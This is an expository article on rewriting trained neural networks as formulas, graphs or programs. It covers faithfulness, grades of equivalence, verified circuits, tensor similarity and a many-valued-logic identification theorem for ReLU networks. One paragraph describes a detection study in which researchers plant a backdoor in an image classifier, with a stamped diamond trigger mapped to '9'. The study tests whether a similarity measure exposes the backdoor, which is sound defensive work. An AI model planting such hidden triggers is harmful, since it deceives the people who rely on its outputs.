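# Describing neural networks as programs, formulas or graphs: what the description must preserve

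## What it means to describe a network as another mathematical object

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. The parameters are then fixed, and anyone who has them can calculate the network's output for any input, but it is much harder to see from them what the network computes in general, or how. Researchers have therefore tried to write trained networks in forms that are easier to read and reason about, such as logical formulas, closed-form equations, graphs and short programs. Each translation keeps some features of the network and drops others, and whether it counts as a description of the network depends on which features it keeps.

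### Feedforward networks

In a feedforward network, data passes through a sequence of layers and never returns to an earlier one. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Neural Networks by Many-Valued Logic*, treat such a network as a set of nodes joined by arrows, with a number on each arrow. A node multiplies the values that arrive from the previous layer by these numbers, the weights, then adds up the results and adds one further number, the bias. Nodes between the input and the output are hidden nodes, and they also apply a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

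r(x) = max(0, x)

The function r leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative numbers into zero. In an example from Zhang and Bölcskei, one node computes r(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1), so its weights are 1 and 2 and its bias is −1. If both inputs are 0.5, the node outputs 0.5. If both are 0.2, the sum is −0.4, so the node outputs 0. A node's output on a particular input is called its activation.

The input-output map of a network is the function it computes from its input values to its output values, regardless of the steps in between. Multiplying by weights and adding a bias is an affine operation, so a ReLU network alternates between affine steps and applications of r. Its input-output map is therefore piecewise affine, meaning that the input space divides into regions and within each region the map is a linear function plus a constant. *The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures* (2023)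 borrows two terms from the study of programming languages, calling the sequence of layers the network's syntax and the function it evaluates to the network's semantics. Many works in deep learning do not clearly separate the two, which matters mainly when one has to say what a description of the network describes.

### Transformers

Modern language models use a more elaborate design, the transformer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it in a way that is useful here. The input is a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. The transformer holds a vector (a list of numbers) at each position. This vector begins as a learned embedding of the token, and many models add a learned vector for the position.

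Each layer then does two things. Its attention heads move information between positions: a head compares the vector at position i with the vectors at the positions up to i, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to 1, and adds a weighted average of transformed vectors to the one at i. After the heads comes a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a small feedforward network that acts on each position separately. If y(i) is the vector at position i before the layer, the two steps are

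Y(i) = y(i) + Σₕ Σⱼ aₕ(i, j) Vₕ y(j)

y_next(i) = Y(i) + MLP(Y(i))

where h runs over the heads, j runs over the positions up to i, aₕ(i, j) is the attention weight and Vₕ is a learned matrix. Both steps add to the vector and neither overwrites it. The vector at a position is therefore the running sum of the original embedding and every layer output so far, and Elhage and colleagues call this sum the residual stream. At the end, one more matrix converts it into a score for each possible next token.

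These equations leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before a head or an MLP uses it. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, write it as

LayerNorm(x) = γ · (x − mean(x)) / √(variance(x) + ε) + β

with learned numbers γ and β and a small constant ε. The divisor changes with the input, so this step is not linear, and it does not merge exactly into the weight matrices next to it. That makes it an obstacle for anyone who wants to rewrite a transformer as something simpler.

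### Formulas, graphs and programs

The parameters already determine everything about a network. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) calls them "a complete but poor representation", because much of what they contain has no bearing on the computation. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their weights, changes the list of parameters but not the algorithm. Similarly, Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating a transformer's residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would not change the model's behavior.

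A formula removes much of this clutter. For inputs between 0 and 1, the single node r(x + y − 1) computes the conjunction x ⊙ y of Łukasiewicz logic, in which statements can have any degree of truth from 0 to 1. When each input is 0 or 1, this is the ordinary "and". Formulas can also come from arithmetic. In *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations*, Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues (2023) use |x − y| as a continuous version of exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when two binary inputs differ and 0 when they agree.

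The same function, |x − y|, has a short description as a decision graph, in which inner nodes test conditions and end nodes hold affine functions. This graph needs only one test, whether x ≥ y. If so, the output is x − y, and otherwise it is y − x.

A state graph suits recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a vector of hidden activations from each step to the next. Van Rossem and Saxe trained such networks to report whether the number of 1s read so far is even or odd. A graph for this task needs only two states. A 1 moves from either state to the other, a 0 leaves the state unchanged, and each state has a fixed output.

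In a computation graph, the nodes are steps in the network's calculation, and an edge connects one step to another that uses its result. For a transformer, according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the nodes are usually attention heads and MLPs, and an edge means that one component reads what another wrote to the residual stream. A circuit is a part of this graph that reproduces a chosen behaviour. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a toy example with two binary inputs and six nodes, whose outputs the network combines by XOR. One node computes x₂, two compute x₁, two compute x₁ XOR x₂, and the last computes x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs x₂. The x₂ node alone is a sufficient circuit, and so is a pair of one x₁ node and one x₁ XOR x₂ node.

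All of these are graphs in the sense of nodes joined by edges. In school mathematics, the "graph of a function" is instead the set of pairs (x, f(x)), often drawn as a curve.

A program is a list of instructions that applies to inputs of any length. Huang and colleagues trained small transformers to find the most frequent character in a string and recovered a program that, in effect, calculates how often each character occurs and gives the highest score to the most common one. They contrast this with circuits, which usually apply to only one input length and one template. A circuit for a string of ten characters has separate connections for each position, while the program uses a single instruction for all ten.

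### What a description can preserve

The most obvious property to preserve is the network's mapping from inputs to outputs. A formula preserves this mapping if it gives the same output as the network on every input in a stated domain.

The pairing of inputs with outputs also defines relations among the inputs, such as "gets the same output as", which sorts them into groups. Preserving this relation is a weaker requirement than preserving the pairing, because renaming the outputs doesn't change the groups. Suppose one network outputs 1 for strings with an odd number of ones and 0 for the rest, and another does the reverse. They disagree on every string but sort the strings into the same two groups. For networks that process sequences, a stronger relation is often more useful, under which two strings are equivalent only if they lead to the same outputs after every possible continuation. Suppose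 a network outputs 1 when the last two symbols are both 1, and 0 otherwise. The strings 0 and 01 both get the output 0, but after a further 1 the outputs are 0 and 1, so a state graph must put those two strings in different states.

A description may also preserve the dependencies between internal steps, meaning which intermediate values the network computes from which others and what would happen downstream if one of them changed. Neither the pairing nor the relations among inputs determines these dependencies, as a small example shows.

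### Two networks that clip a number

Zhang and Bölcskei compare two networks with one input. The first, called "nested" here, has two hidden layers and computes r(1 − r(1 − x)). The second, called "parallel", has a single hidden layer with two nodes and computes r(x) − r(x − 1). Both clip x to the interval from 0 to 1, returning 0 if x is below 0, 1 if x is above 1, and x itself otherwise.

| Input | r(1 − x) | Nested output | r(x) | r(x − 1) | Parallel output |
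|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x < 0 | 1 − x | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 1 − x | x | x | 0 | x |
| x > 1 | 0 | 1 | x | x − 1 | 1 |

In the first two rows 1 − x is not negative, so the inner r of the nested network leaves it unchanged. The outer r then receives 1 − (1 − x) = x and returns 0 if x is negative and x otherwise. In the last row the inner r returns 0, so the output is r(1) = 1. The parallel network also outputs 1 there, since x − (x − 1) = 1.

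The two networks have the same input-output map, and so induce the same relations among inputs, but their internal computations have little in common. In the nested network, the inputs 3 and 5 both produce 0 at the first hidden node, so the difference between them is lost before the second layer. In the parallel network, they produce the pairs (3, 2) and (5, 4), and the difference disappears only in the final subtraction. The parallel network merges the inputs −1 and −2 immediately, while the nested network still has the separate values 2 and 3 after its first layer.

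Zhang and Bölcskei chose the pair to make a point about symmetries, which are changes to a network's parameters or architecture that preserve its input-output map. No sequence of the known symmetries that act within one layer at a time turns the nested network into the parallel one. Because the two networks have the same input-output map, a description that only has to reproduce that map is correct for both if it is correct for either, and a reader cannot learn from it which of the two computations takes place.

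### Behavioural and explanatory faithfulness

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call a description behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. In practice, researchers often report match accuracy, the share of tested inputs on which the description and the network give the same answer.

The oldest work of this kind is rule extraction, which turns a trained network into if-then rules. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, date the first method to 1988 and report that papers surged in the 1990s, declined, and recently picked up again as interest in interpretability returned. A 1995 taxonomy separated "pedagogical" methods, which treat the network as a black box, from "decompositional" ones, which extract rules at each hidden and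 output node and then combine them.

In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik treat the network as a black box. Their algorithm, TREPAN, queries the network and grows a decision tree from its outputs. On four real data sets, the trees agreed with their networks on between 85.7% and 95.9% of test examples. That is fairly close for trees with at most 15 internal nodes, but the procedure does not match those nodes to anything inside the network.

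Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation explanatorily faithful to a model, over some distribution of data, to the extent that the intermediate activations it gives at each layer closely match the model's own. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) stress that this makes faithfulness a matter of degree and relative to the chosen data. They also doubt that layers are the right units to compare, since a computation that takes several layers in one network may take a single layer in another, as in the clipping example. They instead split the model into parts, which need not be layers, and require that each part's description be enough to recover what the part computes. They express this condition with commuting diagrams.

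The clipping networks show how much turns on these details. Consider a program that first caps the input at 1 and then raises any negative result to 0:

u = min(x, 1); output max(0, u)

The program gives the right outputs for both networks. It also fits the inside of the nested network, after a translation. If h is the activation r(1 − x), then u = 1 − h on every input, and the network's output still equals max(0, 1 − h) when h is overwritten with another number. A function such as 1 − h, which translates activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm, is called an alignment map. The program does not fit the parallel network in the same way, because u varies across negative inputs, while each of that network's hidden nodes has the same value for all of them.

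Now take a program that removes negative values first and then subtracts whatever exceeds 1:

v = max(0, x); w = max(0, v − 1); output v − w

On every input, v equals the parallel network's activation r(x) and w equals its activation r(x − 1), so comparing activations on ordinary inputs would not reveal any error. But the program has the wrong dependencies, because it computes w from v, while the network computes r(x − 1) directly from x. If we set x to 3 and force both v and the matching hidden node to 0, the program outputs 0 and the network outputs −2. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require elsewhere that mechanistic explanations be causal, and Gauderis and colleagues note that one can measure faithfulness on data from interventions like this one.

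## When a network and a description count as the same function

The program that clips a number gives the same output as both clipping networks on every real input. Descriptions of trained networks rarely match the network on every input, so researchers often accept a weaker standard, such as matching its outputs on a set of test inputs or matching its most likely answer. A description can meet one of these standards and badly fail another.

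### Grades of sameness

Let f be the network's input-output map and g the function that the description defines. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2022) calls two functions strictly equivalent if f(x) = g(x) for every x in the input domain. This condition is very demanding when the domain contains all real numbers, but much less so when the domain is finite, because g can then take any value between the points in the domain.

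A looser condition allows a small error:

‖f(x) − g(x)‖ < ε for every x in the domain

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a difference, such as by the largest gap in any one output or the sum of all the gaps. These errors can add up. If g is within ε of f, and a simpler function h is within ε of g, then h may be almost 2ε away from f.

Two more grades are common. One requires f and g to agree with high probability when x comes from a stated distribution. The other applies to classifiers, which score each class and choose the one with the highest score. It requires only that f and g always choose the same class.

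The clipping network can illustrate all of these. It becomes a classifier if we treat its output as the score for "high" and 1 minus its output as the score for "low". The table compares the network with two incorrect descriptions.

| Requirement | g(x) = x² | g(x) = max(0, x) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all real x | No: 0.25 instead of 0.5 at x = 0.5 | No: 2 instead of 1 at x = 2 |
| Equal at x = 0 and x = 1 | Yes | Yes |
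| Error below 0.3 for x between 0 and 1 | Yes: at most 0.25 | Yes: no error |
| Error below 0.3 for all real x | No | No |
| Equal with probability above 99.9%, for x from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.25 | No | Yes: 99.997% |
| Same class for all real x | No: "low" instead of "high" at x = 0.6 | Yes |

The function max(0, x) always leads to the right class, although its numerical error grows without limit. Conversely, scores of (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) are very close but lead to different classes.

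Two trained networks can meet one condition for equivalence and fail another. Eleftheriadis and colleagues trained small classifiers to detect three or more consecutive 1s in a string of ten bits, and compared networks with one hidden layer to networks with two. They tested each condition with a solver that either finds an input that violates it or proves that none exists. No pair was strictly equivalent. In one pair, the summed difference in scores always stayed below 5, but the networks chose different classes on at least one input. Another pair stayed within the same bound and always chose the same class.

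### What sampling can establish

The usual way to check a description is to try it on a sample of inputs. Suppose it disagrees with the network on a fraction p of the inputs from some distribution. The chance that n independent inputs reveal no disagreement is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a description disagrees with the network on a fraction p of inputs, and p is about 0.0003, then 10,000 random inputs have a 5% chance of showing no disagreement. So if 10,000 random inputs show none, we can be 95% confident that p is below about 0.03%. In general the limit is about 3/n for n inputs, so lowering it to one in a million takes three million inputs without a disagreement. This calculation assumes that nobody used the test inputs to build the description. Match accuracy, the usual measure for programs recovered from transformers, estimates 1 − p.

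The result holds only for the distribution that produced the inputs. In the table, max(0, x) is wrong whenever x is above 1, which happens about three times in 100,000 draws. A test with 10,000 draws would miss the error about 73% of the time. On numbers spread evenly between 0 and 10, the same description would be wrong 90% of the time. A test that finds no errors gives almost no evidence about inputs that the distribution rarely produces, which is one argument against describing a network from its outputs alone. It also doesn't limit how large an error could be.

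### What a proof adds

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. Hadad and colleagues look for circuits that stay close to the full network over a whole region Z of inputs:

|f_C(z) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every z in Z

f_G is the score the full network gives to the correct class, and f_C is the circuit's score for the same class when every component outside the circuit outputs zero. The region contains every image that differs from one of three chosen images by at most a fixed amount per pixel. To check the condition, Hadad and colleagues join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input and run a verifier on it. A verifier is a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs over a set of inputs.

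They tested this on four small image networks. A standard search, which removes components as long as the outputs still match on the three images themselves, took less than a second per circuit. But only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits it found, depending on the network, met the condition over the whole region. When a search ran the verifier before each removal, all of its circuits met the condition. These circuits were only slightly larger, but each took 3 to 50 minutes to find.

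The pass rate depended heavily on the choice of grade. On a network that recognises handwritten digits, 19% of the circuits from the standard search passed the test above. When the test compared only the winning class with the runner-up, 73% passed, and when it covered the scores of all ten classes, 6% passed. Larger regions also required larger circuits. When Hadad and colleagues raised the allowed change per pixel from 0.01 to 0.05, the average certified circuit grew from 16 to 29 of the network's 31 neurons, which leaves very little simplification.

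Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead prove a lower bound on how often a network is right over its entire domain, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to read four integers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The head gives far more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Since the correct answer is always the maximum, a lower bound on accuracy is also a lower bound on how often the network's output matches the description "output the largest number".

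The simplest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ sequences, about 16.8 million. This gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, and takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. A shorter proof uses the structure of the attention head to show that the network must be right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler sequences, with at most three distinct numbers. It guarantees 95.3% accuracy with about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer. Still shorter proofs use more of the interpretation, and one guarantees 70.2% with 2²¹ operations. Wherever the interpretation leaves part of the network unexplained, the proof must assume the worst case for that part, so the gap between the guaranteed and actual accuracy is a rough measure of what the interpretation misses.

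### Why proofs stay small

Computational complexity is one obstacle to checking equivalence. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) proves that deciding whether two ReLU networks always choose the same class is coNP-complete, as earlier work had shown for deciding whether their outputs always agree within ε. All known algorithms for such problems take exponential time in the worst case. Teuber and colleagues track the difference between two networks layer by layer, which usually made checks of agreement within ε more than ten times faster but gave no advantage for checking the chosen class. Even nearly identical networks can be hard to compare. When Eleftheriadis and colleagues changed two of the 7,960 parameters of a digit classifier, their solver could not determine within ten minutes whether the old and new versions were equivalent under any of the three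 approximate criteria they tried.

Another obstacle is that worst-case errors multiply. Gross and colleagues could replace each of several weight matrices with a simpler one and introduce only a small error. But without information about how these errors combine, a proof must allow for the worst combination, and the resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), researchers have also had to write such proofs by hand so far, which is the main bottleneck for larger models.

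Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply verification to language models, but only one layer at a time. They study surrogates, simpler networks that stand in for part of a model. One kind, the sparse autoencoder, rebuilds the residual stream from a small number of active features. For the first layer of GPT-2, they certified that the typical error stays below 1 in every coordinate when synonyms replace words in the input. This bound is not very precise, because the same substitutions can shift the model's own residual stream by as much.

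Later layers did worse, and loose bounds don't fully explain this, because direct searches also found larger errors there. Retraining one surrogate with the verifier's bounds as part of its objective cut the certified error by about 90%. These results don't provide a guarantee for the whole model, because verifiers cannot yet follow a set of inputs through all of GPT-2, so Ladner and Althoff construct a separate region of activations at each layer. Circuits also lack such guarantees. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) say they know of no established way to obtain provably correct circuits for real-world transformers.

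### Tensor similarity

For one class of networks, algebra can do some of this work. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, introduce a measure called tensor similarity for multilinear models. These networks multiply values together where ordinary networks apply an activation function. One bilinear layer computes

A(x) = D((Lx̃) ⊙ (Rx̃))

where D, L and R are weight matrices, x̃ is the input with an extra entry equal to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each output is a polynomial of degree 2 in the inputs. Further layers raise the degree, and a modified form of attention fits the same scheme.

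The coefficients of the polynomials form an array called the weight tensor. Two different tensors can stand for the same polynomial, just as 3x₁x₂ + x₂x₁ and 2x₁x₂ + 2x₂x₁ both equal 4x₁x₂. Averaging the coefficients over every order of the factors removes this ambiguity. Tensor similarity then compares two models much as a cosine compares two vectors. In the version that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues prefer, the score for a single layer is

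sim(A, B) = E[A(x) · B(x)] / √(E[‖A(x)‖²] · E[‖B(x)‖²])

where E is the average over inputs from a standard normal distribution. The averages come directly from the weights, without any sampling. The score lies between −1 and 1, and it equals 1 exactly when A = λB for some positive number λ. Symmetries such as reordering the neurons do not affect it.

A score of 1 applies to all inputs, even those that the formula's distribution almost never produces, because two polynomials that agree with probability 1 under a normal distribution must agree everywhere. The clipping network and max(0, x) can agree on half the number line and differ beyond it because they are not polynomials. A score slightly below 1 is much less informative, because it is an average and does not limit the error on any particular input.

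The full tensors of deep networks are too large to build, so the method averages over orderings within each layer separately. A score of 1 still implies that two networks compute the same function up to a positive factor, but networks that compute the same function may no longer score 1. For example, one network might square x₁ and x₂ and then multiply the squares, while another multiplies x₁ by x₂ and then squares the product. Both compute x₁²x₂², but the layer-by-layer calculation gives them a similarity of 0.

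Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues planted a backdoor in a one-layer network that reads house numbers. They stamped a small black diamond on 10% of the training images and labelled those images "9". The network learned to answer "9" to 96% of stamped images, while its accuracy on normal test images stayed at 81%. They then measured how sharply each method of comparing networks separates versions from before and after they planted the backdoor. For each method, they subtracted the average similarity between the two groups from the average similarity within them. Comparing outputs on normal images gave a gap of 0.09. Tensor similarity gave 0.24, or 0.43 for the part of the tensor that produces the score for "9". Comparing outputs on stamped images gave 0.62, but that requires knowing the trigger in advance.

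The measure also identified the stages at which a network learned, forgot and relearned the digit 9. In a network learning modular addition, it showed that the weights kept reorganising after accuracy on unseen examples had jumped to 100%. The largest test used a two-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, trained on ordinary text. In that test, the measure separated phases of training that other measures did not clearly distinguish.

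These experiments all compare one network with another. Comparing a network with a formula would require writing the formula as a polynomial of the same kind. The method does not apply to ReLU networks or to most current language models.

### The lookup table

Equivalence alone does not make a description good. A table could describe one of Gross and colleagues' transformers exactly, with a row for each of the 64⁴ possible sequences and a column for each of the 64 output scores. It would meet every grade of equivalence above, but it would contain about a billion numbers, while the network has only about 8,300 parameters. The description "output the largest number" is wrong on roughly 0.08% of sequences but explains far more.

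A useful description should also be much shorter than the table, and preferably shorter than the list of parameters. It must be accurate too, since "always output 63" is very short but right only about 6% of the time. Gross and colleagues combine brevity and accuracy in one measure. For each of their proofs, they estimate how many free numbers one would still need to specify the network's behaviour, given the structure that the proof assumes. Running the network on every sequence leaves 2³⁰, the same as the lookup table, while the proof that guarantees 95.3% accuracy leaves about 2¹⁴. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) favours such proofs as a test of explanations because they reward both accuracy and simplicity.

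A description should also hold for inputs that weren't used to make it. A rule based on 1,000 sequences predicts the network's answers to the remaining 16.8 million and can be wrong about them, whereas a table of the same 1,000 gives no prediction for the rest. A short program can also cover the whole domain of a network that accepts strings of any length, which no finite table can do.

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. "Output the largest number" is short because English has a word for "largest", but in a language with only addition and ReLU the same rule takes several steps. Comparing the lengths of two descriptions therefore makes sense only if both use the same basic operations.

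## ReLU networks as formulas of many-valued logic

The basic operations of Łukasiewicz logic are so close to those of a ReLU network that formulas and networks can be translated exactly into each other. Zhang and Bölcskei use this translation to show that two networks have the same input-output map exactly when the laws of the logic turn one network's formula into the other's. Such a derivation proves that the networks agree on every input in a domain, not only on sampled ones. Whether the formulas help anyone understand a network depends largely on their length.

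### The logic and its ReLU units

Łukasiewicz logic has three basic operations, which correspond to "not", "or" and "and":

¬x = 1 − x

x ⊕ y = min(1, x + y)

x ⊙ y = max(0, x + y − 1)

If x = 0.7 and y = 0.5, then ¬x = 0.3, x ⊕ y = 1 and x ⊙ y = 0.2. When x and y are 0 or 1, these operations give the same results as in Boolean logic. For values between 0 and 1, some Boolean laws fail. For example, "x or x" always equals x in Boolean logic, but 0.3 ⊕ 0.3 = 0.6. Other laws still hold, such as ¬¬x = x and x ⊕ ¬x = 1.

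A formula combines variables and the constants 0 and 1 using these operations. Its truth function gives the formula's value for every choice of values for the variables. McNaughton proved in 1951 that a function of n inputs, with inputs and output all between 0 and 1, is the truth function of some formula exactly when it is continuous and piecewise affine with integer coefficients. *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas* (2026) describes how later authors extended this correspondence to networks with rational and then real parameters, by adding operations that divide or multiply a truth value by a number.

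Each operation needs at most one ReLU. Negation is already affine, and the other two are

x ⊕ y = 1 − r(1 − x − y)

x ⊙ y = r(x + y − 1)

Connecting these pieces in the order of a formula's operations therefore produces a ReLU network for that formula.

### From a network to a formula

Zhang and Bölcskei (2024), in *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks*, give a procedure for the opposite direction, from network to formula. It applies to a network that has integer weights and biases and whose inputs and output always lie between 0 and 1.

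**Step 1: clip the nodes.** A hidden node may output a number above 1, which can't be a degree of truth. The procedure replaces such a node by several nodes that use a different activation function, clip(t) = min(1, max(0, t)). This is the same function that the two clipping networks compute. If a node's sum t never exceeds 2, for instance, then

r(t) = clip(t) + clip(t − 1)

and larger sums need more terms. The node r(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) has a sum between −1 and 2, so it becomes two nodes, clip(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) and clip(x₁ + 2x₂ − 2). If both inputs are 0.9, these output 1 and 0.7, which add up to the original 1.7.

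**Step 2: write a formula for each node.** Let f be the weighted sum inside a clipped node, and suppose that x₁ has a positive coefficient. Then

clip(f) = (clip(f − x₁) ⊕ x₁) ⊙ clip(f − x₁ + 1)

Both clipped terms on the right have a coefficient of x₁ that is smaller by 1. For negative coefficients, the rule clip(f) = ¬clip(1 − f) first reverses the signs. Repeating these rules eventually removes every variable from inside the clips. The procedure can stop sooner for a term whose sum is never above 0 or never below 1, because that term is simply 0 or 1. In the example,

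clip(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) = (clip(2x₂ − 1) ⊕ x₁) ⊙ clip(2x₂) = ((x₂ ⊙ x₂) ⊕ x₁) ⊙ (x₂ ⊕ x₂)

If x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.2, the weighted sum is 0.3. In the formula, x₂ ⊙ x₂ is 0 and x₂ ⊕ x₂ is 0.4, so the result is 0.9 ⊙ 0.4 = 0.3, which matches the weighted sum. The other node, clip(x₁ + 2x₂ − 2), becomes x₁ ⊙ (x₂ ⊙ x₂).

The third step is substitution. In a later layer, the variables in a node's formula stand for the outputs of the previous layer. Replacing them with the earlier nodes' formulas, layer by layer, gives a single formula in the network's inputs. Every step preserves the function exactly, so the formula and the network are equivalent on the whole domain.

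### Symmetries within a layer

Two networks can have the same input-output map because a symmetry connects them. Zhang and Bölcskei illustrate the familiar symmetries with a network whose first hidden layer contains the nodes r(−x) and r(2x).

A permutation symmetry reorders the nodes in a layer together with their weights. Suppose two nodes in a layer output 0 and 6 at x = 3, and a node in the next layer gives them the weights 1 and 0 and adds a bias of 1. That node computes 1·0 + 0·6 + 1 = 1. Swapping the two nodes along with their weights gives 0·6 + 1·0 + 1, which is also 1.

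A scaling symmetry multiplies a node's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divides its outgoing weights by that number. For example, it can replace r(2x) with 2r(x), both of which equal 6 at x = 3.

An affine symmetry uses an equation between shifted and rescaled copies of the activation function. It can replace one node by several in the same layer, or merge several into one:

r(2x) = r(2x − 1) − r(1 − 2x) + r(−2x) + 1

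At x = 3 the right-hand side is 5 − 0 + 0 + 1 = 6, and at x = −1 it is 0 − 3 + 2 + 1 = 0. Permutation and scaling are special cases of affine symmetries.

Each of these changes affects the nodes of one layer and the weights connected to them. The changes can alter the number of nodes but not the number of layers, so they cannot turn the nested clipping network into the parallel one, which has one layer fewer.

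This problem does not arise for every activation function. For tanh networks, Vlačić and Bölcskei had earlier proved that all redundancy comes from affine symmetries, all of which follow from tanh(t) = −tanh(−t). Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick report in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* that some ReLU networks have only permutation and scaling symmetries, while others have additional, hidden ones.

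### The clipping networks as formulas

Suppose the input x lies between 0 and 1. In the nested network, r(1 − r(1 − x)), the inner node computes 1 − x, which is ¬x. The outer node computes 1 minus that, so the network's formula is ¬¬x, which the double-negation law reduces to x. In the parallel network, r(x) − r(x − 1), the first term is x and r(x − 1) is 0, so this network's formula also reduces to x. The double-negation law therefore connects two networks that no affine symmetry could connect.

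The example is easier than it looks because the inner ReLU never clips its input on this domain, so the nested network's extra layer has no effect. Zhang and Bölcskei therefore call this symmetry "pseudo-deep". The formula x also doesn't represent the clipping, which happens only outside the domain.

On a wider domain, the equality takes more work. Let x run from −1 to 2, and let t = (x + 1)/3, so that t runs from 0 to 1. The inner node r(1 − x) can now output up to 2, so step 1 splits it into clip(1 − x) and clip(−x). The nested network becomes

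¬(clip(1 − x) ⊕ clip(−x)) = clip(x) ⊙ clip(x + 1)

while the parallel network computes clip(x), which in terms of t is ((t ⊙ t) ⊕ t) ⊙ (t ⊕ t). The two agree because clip(x + 1) is already 1 whenever clip(x) is above 0. Double negation alone cannot establish this.

### The complete identification theorem

The general problem is to find a complete set of symmetries. For a given class of networks and domain, a set of symmetries is complete if any two networks in the class that agree on the whole domain can be turned into each other by applying finitely many symmetries from the set.

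The logician Chang had already solved the corresponding problem for formulas. By his completeness theorem, any two Łukasiewicz formulas with the same truth function can be turned into each other by applying the logic's axioms finitely many times. Zhang and Bölcskei list sixteen axioms, which fall into three groups by their effect on a network.

| Axioms | Example | Effect on a network |
|---|---|---|
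| Commutative laws | x ⊕ y = y ⊕ x | Reorder the nodes in a layer |
| Laws about constants and negation | x ⊙ ¬x = 0 | Mostly remove a constant part or a redundant step |
| Associative laws and the laws for maximum and minimum | (x ⊙ ¬y) ⊕ y = (y ⊙ ¬x) ⊕ x | Rearrange several layers together |

Both sides of the last equation equal the larger of x and y. If x = 0.8 and y = 0.3, the left side is 0.5 ⊕ 0.3 = 0.8 and the right side is 0 ⊕ 0.8 = 0.8.

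The theorem then follows. If two networks have the same input-output map, their extracted formulas have the same truth function, so one formula can be derived from the other by Chang's theorem. Conversely, every axiom preserves the truth function, so if one network's formula can be derived from the other's, the two networks have the same input-output map.

In its basic version, the theorem covers feedforward ReLU networks of any depth and width with one output node and integer weights and biases. Their inputs and output must lie between 0 and 1. The networks must also be non-degenerate, which means that they satisfy four conditions:

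- Every hidden node is positive for some input in the domain.
- Every hidden node is 0 for some input in the domain.
- No two nodes in a layer compute the same function of the layer before.
- Every hidden node has at least one outgoing weight that is not 0.

These conditions exclude networks with nodes that are easy to delete or merge. On the domain from 0 to 1, they exclude the parallel clipping network, because r(x − 1) is never positive there. On the domain from −1 to 2, both clipping networks satisfy the conditions.

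Zhang and Bölcskei extend the theorem in several directions. When the inputs are restricted to a grid such as 0, 0.5 and 1, more networks count as equivalent, so the logic needs more axioms. For instance, x ⊕ x ⊕ x = x ⊕ x on this grid. Rational weights require a division operation for each positive whole number, and real weights require an operation that multiplies by r for each number r from 0 to 1. The version for real weights also covers any domain where each input is bounded, once the inputs and the output are rescaled. It has infinitely many axioms because it includes a separate scaling law for every positive number up to 1.

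The theorem does not cover all real inputs at once, or other activation functions. It also does not cover transformers, because their attention weights and layer normalisation are not piecewise affine.

### From the formula back to the network

Substituting everything into one formula discards the network's layers. Zhang and Bölcskei give two networks that both compute max(0, 6x − 5) for x between 0 and 1:

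r(r(4x − 3) + r(2x − 1) − 1)

r(3r(2x − 1) − 2)

Their formulas both consist of six copies of x joined by ⊙, with the brackets in different places. Because ⊙ is associative, the brackets don't affect the value, but they are the only part of the formulas that shows that one network has two nodes in its first hidden layer and the other has one.

Zhang and Bölcskei therefore stop before the substitution in step 3 and keep a substitution graph, which is the layered graph of the clipped network with a formula at each node. The graph is in normal form if every node's formula is one that step 2 produces for a single clipped node.

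One can recover the network from such a graph. The truth function of each node's formula is clip(weighted sum + bias). Wherever this value lies strictly between 0 and 1, the clip has no effect, so the values there determine the weights and the bias. One then uses the parallel clipping network, clip(t) = r(t) − r(t − 1), to turn each clipped node back into ReLU nodes. Finally, one merges duplicates and deletes nodes whose outgoing weights cancel. This recovers a non-degenerate network exactly, with the same layers and weights.

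The graph therefore preserves the dependencies between internal steps, while the single formula preserves only the input-output map. But the graph has at least as many nodes as the network, so it translates the network into another notation without simplifying it.

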